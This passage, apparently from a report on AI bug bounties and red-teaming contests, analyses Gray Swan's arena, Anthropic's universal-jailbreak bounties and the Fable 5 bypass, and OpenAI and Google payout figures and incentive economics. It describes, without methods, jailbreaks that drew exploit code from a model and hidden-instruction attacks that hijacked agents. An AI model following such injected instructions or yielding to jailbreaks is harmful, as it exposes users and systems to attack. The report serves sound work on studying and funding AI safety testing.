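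It makes sense to withhold working attacks from the public until developers have had time to respond. The arrangement also gives two governments evidence that no single company controls, and the published paper ranks the models by how often attacks succeeded, which is awkward for the developers whose models did worst. But the contest is only partly independent of the developers, since employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

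*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a Reflection AI model, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for hidden-instruction attacks on agents, and Gray Swan planned to release new settings each week until 2 November. Reflection AI entered Beam as one of the targets.

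The new rules cover cases where an agent under attack may do something nobody intended. A human must direct each agent being tested, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that is misbehaving. The company also runs private arenas for developers, sometimes with models that have no safeguards. Participants in these arenas are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements.

### What a null result can prove

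When developers release a model, they cite testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak, although this proves much less than finding even one, which would show that the safeguard can be beaten. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours of testing, ITPro reported. Outside testing organisations had not found one either.

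The earlier formula gives a rough idea of what a 1,000-hour test can rule out. If the average time to find a universal jailbreak were less than about 330 hours, the test would have found at least one in 95% of cases or more. So the result is good evidence that the average is longer than 330 hours. Ten people working eight-hour days would put in 330 hours in just over four days. For Anthropic's first test, which took 3,000 hours, the equivalent figure is 1,000 hours. If Fable 5 had been as easy to break as the public demonstration of 2025, a 1,000-hour test would have had a 76% chance of finding no universal jailbreak.

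Even these modest conclusions assume that every hour of testing is equally useful. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on their results, so 50 hours from skilled testers might reveal more than 1,000 hours from less skilled ones. The hour counts are also uncertain, because in the protocol that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, Anthropic's testers self-report how long each jailbreak took to develop. When Anthropic counts queries, it excludes users whose requests the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, because some people may have been using their free access for something other than testing.

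A null result also applies only to the questions on the list. Within days of Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards, which led to the government order described earlier. Anthropic says the researchers' method got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If this account is right, the bounty result was still correct, because the bypass was minor and far from universal.

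Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) gives a very different account of the same weeks, saying that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anthropic also rejected another researcher's claim of a jailbreak. According to Kovacs, the company concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

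Both sides could be right about the facts and disagree about what counts as a failure. "No universal jailbreaks" is a precise claim about one kind of failure, but a customer or an official could easily take it to mean that the safeguards work. A narrow jailbreak can still be serious if what it reveals is dangerous enough. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks allows for this by letting staff raise the final rating for a single very harmful output.

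The definition matters more when the firm that wrote it also marks the entries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, argue that developers have a reason to understate what testers find, because developers like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. Both authors work in AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. They want firms to publish their marking criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. They don't show that any firm has marked an entry unfairly, which would be very hard for an outsider to show under the present rules.

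Evidence from outside the contests also suggests caution about null results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, publicly known techniques. AISI reported in December 2025 that safeguards had improved but that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It is therefore better to treat a null result as an estimate of how much effort an attack would take. That estimate would be more useful if firms published the number of testers, their experience and the exact success rule along with the hours.

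In 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice for firms on such programmes, *From bugs to bypasses*. Professional Security reports that the advice draws on AISI's experience of judging Gray Swan's contest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies broadly welcomed bounties for safeguard bypasses but warned that offering one does not automatically make a model safer. They advised firms to define the scope clearly, make reports easy to track and reproduce, and deal with the weaknesses their own staff can find before inviting anyone else.

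If a firm ignores the advice to look for flaws internally first, the first winner may collect $25,000 for something an employee would have found quickly, and the firm will learn little about harder attacks. The agencies left several questions open, including what incentives participants need and how public a programme should be.

### Who finds it worth entering

A prize that goes only to the first winner can be a poor offer to testers. Suppose a firm accepts 50 equally good testers for a $25,000 prize, and there is an even chance that one of them will win it. Each can expect $250 on average, or $6.25 an hour for 40 hours of work, and at least 49 of the 50 will get nothing. Someone much better than the others can expect more, and some people enjoy the problem enough to work on it anyway. But a professional with paying clients has little reason to spend a week on it.

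The rule also discourages testers from sharing what they know. Two testers who have each solved half of the problem would benefit from working together, but whoever speaks first risks giving the other the missing half. Firms can reduce this problem by accepting teams, and a team of two won the universal jailbreak prize in Anthropic's demonstration. Once someone has won, anyone who finds a different method has no financial reason to report it, even though the firm needs to fix that one too.

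Anthropic's continuing programme avoids this by paying for each new universal jailbreak. The programme costs more if the safeguards turn out to be weak, and staff have to decide which jailbreaks count as new. Gray Swan's range of prizes gives more people a reason to keep trying, but prizes for the number of successes also reward people who use small variations of one method against many targets.

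Vetting can exclude capable people because some skilled jailbreakers don't have a relevant job. Kahn reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. OpenAI's application asks for a name, an affiliation and experience, and the GPT-5 round also asked for a track record and a 150-word plan. A lawyer with no history in security or biology might have struggled to get in before having Arena results to cite.

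Anthropic said it limited entry to its May 2025 round so that it could give a small group prompt feedback. Anyone could try its public demonstration, which used questions about chemical weapons, so a dangerous subject does not by itself rule out an open contest.

Open entry may matter less as targets become more complicated. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking an agent takes much more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. But he also thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena has beginners' challenges that run between contests, and Gray Swan invites its top performers to join paid testing work. Developers could use results in such challenges to choose testers for their private programmes, which would be fairer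 than judging ability by affiliation.

Some people who would pass the vetting stay away because of the secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a comment on the GPT-5.5 contest from someone who called the subject "very much within my areas of interest" but thought a non-disclosure agreement was a lot to ask. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing but requires no such agreement. Anyone can use it, report the same jailbreak to other developers, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

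## What programmes have paid and found

In spring 2026 OpenAI advertised rewards of up to $100,000 for security flaws, but its average payout over the previous three months was $590.95. Quinn reports this average, which comes from the bounty platform Bugcrowd, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The maximum is for disastrous flaws that researchers may never find, and most of the flaws they do find are minor.

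Even the average payout overstates what a typical report earns, because it leaves out reports that earn nothing. In the older Bugcrowd records described in the background section, 18.5% of submissions to paying programmes earned money. If the same share held at OpenAI, the average report would have earned about $109.

### Google's payments in 2025

Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 researchers in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. The average per researcher rose 28%, to about $22,900. Few people earn close to the top sums. The highest-paid researcher earned $811,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*.

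Google paid about $890,000, or 5% of the total, to people who reported AI flaws. One person earned nearly as much as all of them together. Google paid $3.7 million for flaws in Chrome, more than $3.5 million for those in its cloud services and $2.9 million for those in Android and Google devices. It paid less for other kinds of abuse ($482,000) and for open-source software ($327,000) than for AI.

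The 5% figure is a poor measure of how dangerous AI flaws are. Google paid $250,000 for a full attack on Chrome, and four rewards of that size would exceed its AI payments for the year. Google's dedicated AI bounty also opened only in October.

Press accounts differ on how much that new bounty paid. Heise online reports $390,000, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports $350,000. SecurityWeek attributes the entire $890,000 to it, which is probably a mistake, because Google paid more than $400,000 of its AI rewards at an event in April, six months before the bounty opened.

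Google's new dedicated AI bounty paid at least $350,000 in about three months. All other AI rewards that year, excluding the April event, came to only about $100,000 to $140,000. Clearer rules and separate reward amounts may have attracted more reports, but some of the $350,000 may have come from an event Google held in Mexico City that October, which included AI among its targets.

AI payments were very low at first. Brown and Jaycox reported in December 2024 that Google had received over 140 reports about generative AI products in a little over a year and paid more than $50,000 for them. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across Google's other bounties. That is roughly 23 changes, or about $2,100 in rewards per change.

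The similar rate is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that reports about AI were no more likely to be useless than ordinary ones. But some of the rejected reports may have described real flaws. Google's staff sometimes could not reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report and a clear video, and could not tell whether they or the researcher had made a mistake, or whether the flaw appeared only once in a hundred attempts.

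### Google's invited events

Google also invites selected researchers to live hacking events. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives the number of reports and total rewards for four of these events, and the averages below are calculated from those figures.

| Event in 2025 | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, AI products | over 70 | over $400,000 | about $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale, cloud products | 130 | $1.6 million | about $12,300 |
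| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 | about $4,900 |
| Mexico City, mixed targets including AI | 107 | $566,000 | about $5,300 |

The average cloud report earned more than twice as much as the average AI report. But the cloud average was unusually high, and the AI average was slightly above those for Las Vegas and Mexico City.

Differences in reward rates could explain much of the gap. The top cloud reward was $151,515, according to Google (2025), about 26 times the average for an AI report. In April 2025 Google still set rewards for AI flaws under its abuse rules. Its abuse programme had paid over $290,000 for more than 250 valid bugs in 2024, an average of roughly $1,160. Google doesn't publish the severity of the reports from each event, so outsiders can't compare the rewards for AI and cloud flaws that did similar damage.

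The counts may not match either, because Google describes the Tokyo figure as reports "filed", while heise online and TechRadar describe it as valid reports. If some reports earned nothing, the average for paid reports was higher than $5,700.

These averages are also a poor guide for someone working alone at home, because Google chose the participants for their skill. The four events accounted for 17% of Google's rewards for the year, and the Tokyo event alone accounted for about 45% of its AI rewards.

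### OpenAI's record

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, Bugcrowd listed 14 rewarded flaws within about a day, with an average payment of $1,287.50, Pringle reported. This suggests that some testing had begun before the launch. By March 2025 OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later the count was 417, so OpenAI had rewarded about as many submissions in that year as in the first two.

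Over the same three years, the recent average fell by more than half, even though OpenAI raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. Researchers may have found the easier serious flaws first, or the growing number of participants may have reported more of the minor ones. The first average covers only 14 payments, so one large reward could also have inflated it.

The average payment of $591 predates November 2026, when OpenAI raised its rewards. The average may rise less steeply than the rewards did, because an average of $591 suggests that most rewarded flaws were probably of low severity, and Pogorelec does not list low-severity flaws among those whose rewards rose.

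OpenAI's safety bounty has paid far less often. A few days after its public launch in March 2026, Bugcrowd listed two rewarded reports with an average payment of $500. By June, it listed six, and the recent average was $250, the minimum reward, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

If the average equals the minimum, every reward in those three months must have been exactly $250. The two rewards that averaged $500 must therefore have been paid before then. According to the essay, the programme began in July 2025, eight months before its public launch, so OpenAI may have paid those two during a private trial. Six payments are too few to show what OpenAI would pay for a serious safety flaw.

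### Why so few safety reports have earned money

The essay offers three explanations: OpenAI's systems may already be mostly robust, too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules strictly to save money. Its author thinks robustness is the most likely. The rules and prices suggest other explanations.

Robust systems would produce few valid reports, and perhaps only trivial ones. But participants in Gray Swan's contest of late 2025 hijacked AI agents thousands of times, which makes it less likely that there was almost nothing to find in OpenAI's products. The contest does not prove that those products are easy to hijack, because its agents ran in invented settings and some of the models were much weaker than others.

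The evidence for narrow scope is more direct. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which many people want to study. Brown and Jaycox found that many researchers were discovering flaws that Google's programme did not accept. Google now directs people to report content problems through the feedback buttons in its products, which record the model version and the user's context, according to Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. Those reports may be useful, but bounty figures don't include them.

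OpenAI's staff can also move reports between its two bounties, so the best safety reports may be counted as security flaws, leaving only minor ones in the count of six.

Low rewards could keep professionals away, because someone who can hijack an agent can skip a programme that pays at most $7,500 for others that pay several times as much. The effect of low awareness is harder to judge. News sites covered the launch, but an ordinary ChatGPT user who sees an agent do something alarming may not know that OpenAI pays for reports of it. The essay suggests advertising the programme inside the chatbot.

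OpenAI could test all of these explanations with records it presumably keeps.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Robust systems | Many skilled attempts, few of which staff could reproduce |
| Narrow scope | Many working attacks rejected as out of scope |
| Transfers | Serious reports moved to the security bounty |
| Low rewards | Few experienced participants, and more after a price rise |
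| Little awareness | Few participants of any kind, and more after publicity at the same price |
| Strict judging | Minimum rewards for flaws that engineers fixed urgently |

The November increase in rewards seems to have applied only to the security bounty, so it can help test whether rewards affect what researchers work on. If skilled researchers move from safety to security work in the following months, rewards matter. If safety reports stay at the same low level, scope or awareness is more likely to be the obstacle. For now, narrow scope and transfers are the best-supported explanations because both follow from OpenAI's published rules, but those rules don't show how many good reports the programme has turned away or moved.

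### Whether higher rewards bring better reports

Google ran something close to this test on conventional bugs. In July 2024 it roughly tripled the top rewards in its general bounty, from $31,337 to $101,010, but left those for its least important products unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the bugs Google received before the increase with those from the six months after it. It uses Google's internal records of 957 bugs from 487 people, and most of its authors work at Google.

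They measured the response as an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in bugs per month / percentage change in average reward

An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the average reward doubles the number of bugs. The table gives the results for all bugs and for two overlapping groups.

| | Bugs per month | Average reward | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 to 48.3 (+37%) | $1,507 to $4,175 (+177%) | 0.21 |
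| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 (+55%) | $2,292 to $7,558 (+230%) | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 to 4.7 (+211%) | $5,064 to $13,017 (+157%) | 1.34 |

Google's monthly spending on rewards, calculated by multiplying the number of bugs by the average reward, rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, or roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. That is a lot to pay for a minor flaw, but not for one in Google's most sensitive systems.

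The number of bugs found in those systems rose from about one every three months to about three a month. The elasticity for this group was 7.24, but because so few bugs were found beforehand, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32. The response to higher pay for exceptional reports is also uncertain. Reviewers label reports exceptional based on their quality, so some of the increase may come from people writing up the same kinds of bug more carefully.

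The evidence for a rise in the total is weaker than the 37% suggests. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in all bugs in July 2024 and found no clear one. The total did not rise when they excluded cloud bugs, though the number of bugs in the most sensitive systems still did. Two Google bounties also received 11% more bugs a month, and their average reward rose by 76%, even though their price lists had not changed.

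In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) found a similarly weak overall response on HackerOne, where Ng worked, with a median elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, a firm that doubled its rewards would get about 20% more valid reports. The Google study also shows that the response can be weak overall but strong at the top.

This seems at first to conflict with *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), whose survey found that money was among bug hunters' most important motives. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of participant: professionals, who choose their targets partly by how much they pay, and people who stumble on a bug while using a product. The second group will report a bug for any reasonable sum, but a higher reward doesn't help them find another.

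### Newcomers and veterans

The number of people who joined Google's bounty each month hardly changed after the increase, but the newcomers included a small group who were unusually productive. Existing participants moved towards the most valuable bugs and found fewer of middling importance. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether these productive newcomers were more skilled, worked harder for the money, or had left other firms' bounties.

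If many came from other firms' programmes, those firms lost some of what Google gained. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that each newly launched programme reduced submissions to existing ones. It also found that older programmes received fewer bugs, and that a person's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell rapidly with each success. Researchers tend to use up the techniques they know, so a programme needs new people who know different techniques.

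The same paper also draws on economics to suggest that a firm with one outstanding contributor may do better to hire that person than to keep buying from them.

Rules designed to keep out bad reports can also drive away good researchers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) uses an economic model to argue that researchers value the reputation they gain by taking part, and that a firm can't easily make up for extra obstacles with higher rewards, because these attract so few additional reports. This is relevant to the submission limits that platforms and firms have introduced against machine-written reports. However, the argument relies on the number of reports responding weakly to rewards overall, and Google's results suggest that money can still attract the few people who find the most serious bugs.

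### Which findings may apply to AI

The effect of high prices on skilled people is the most likely to carry over to AI bounties, because it depends on how professionals choose between employers. A firm that wants someone to spend a month trying to hijack its AI agents probably has to pay well for the result. But some of the people best at finding AI flaws have no career in security, and they may not follow bounty prices at all.

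The decline in each person's discoveries may carry over less well. Every few months, a new model can undo old defences or introduce new weaknesses, giving experienced testers a fresh target. The same person can also keep rewording one jailbreak, so a steady stream of reports does not necessarily mean they are finding anything new. Exhaustion is still a concern in private programmes, where a fixed group of testers may run out of ideas just when the company starts to treat their lack of success as evidence of safety.

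The finding least likely to hold is that higher rewards have only a weak effect on the total number of reports. Wang and colleagues ended their data at the close of 2024, partly to avoid the effects of AI tools. When a person had to spend days on each bug, doubling the reward could not double the output. Someone with an automated tool can respond to a higher reward by running it for longer, though much of the extra output may be worthless.

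### Cost compared with internal testing

Checking reports of AI flaws may cost more than the rewards, although Piao and colleagues note that bounties often cost less than internal security work. If each of Google's first 140 AI reports had taken five hours to check, at $100 an hour for staff time, checking would have cost $70,000, compared with a little over $50,000 in rewards. Most of that time would have gone on the five in six reports that led to no change.

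A fair comparison also needs to account for what the firm would have found without outsiders. If its own engineers would have found a bug a week later, a $10,000 reward buys only one week of protection, which is worth far less than learning of a bug they would never have found. Wang and colleagues call this a major open question, even though they had access to Google's internal records.

AI is changing the case for bounties by making firms' own testing cheaper. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced an internal security sprint in which its staff and researchers from Cathedral, an outside security company, would use OpenAI's models to attack its systems and test fixes. The announcement also mentioned improvements to OpenAI's bounty, so the company evidently does not see internal testing as a replacement for it. Outsiders may be most useful for finding unexpected ways to use a product, which a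 team that knows how it should work can easily miss.

### Examples and missing records

One AI flaw that Google paid for in 2025 involved its Gemini assistant on Android. Researchers found that logic errors in how Gemini ran on the device let someone get past the lock screen, heise online reports. If an assistant carries out the wrong requests on a locked phone, a thief can reach things that should require the owner's PIN. Engineers can correct this security flaw by changing what the assistant may do while the phone is locked, without retraining the model.

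Heise online gives neither the reward for the Gemini flaw nor the date of a fix. The prompt injection in Cursor and the flaw in Amazon's Model Context Protocol server both have fixes but no known payment. The payments for the jailbreaks in Anthropic's public demonstration are clear, but a lasting fix is harder to establish. None of these cases is documented as completely as the phone-number leak at Google, where the public record includes the amount paid and a date for every step.

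Figures for whole programmes have similar gaps. Google rewarded 62 of 192 reports on open-source software in 2025, a success rate of 32%, which researchers need to know before deciding whether to take part. For cloud services, it published the number of reports it processed (1,774) and the number of people it paid (143), but one person can submit several reports, so the success rate can't be calculated from these figures. The published figures for AI in 2025 don't include the total number of reports, so even the average reward for the year can't be calculated.

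Few firms publish how many reports they reject or how long they take to fix valid ones. Without rejection counts, outsiders cannot distinguish a firm that rejected nine good reports and paid for one from a firm that received only one and paid for it. OpenAI's 2024 rules set a 90-day target for clearing a report for publication, but the target does not show how long clearance actually takes.

OpenAI publishes records of some flaws in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2025) applies this policy to technical flaws that outsiders report and that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. A record can show that a flaw existed, but the catalogue was not designed to track rewards or rejected reports. A harmful action by an AI agent would not normally meet the definition if it breached nobody's access rights. A researcher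 could therefore report one and receive $250, and the only public trace would be a slightly higher figure on Bugcrowd.
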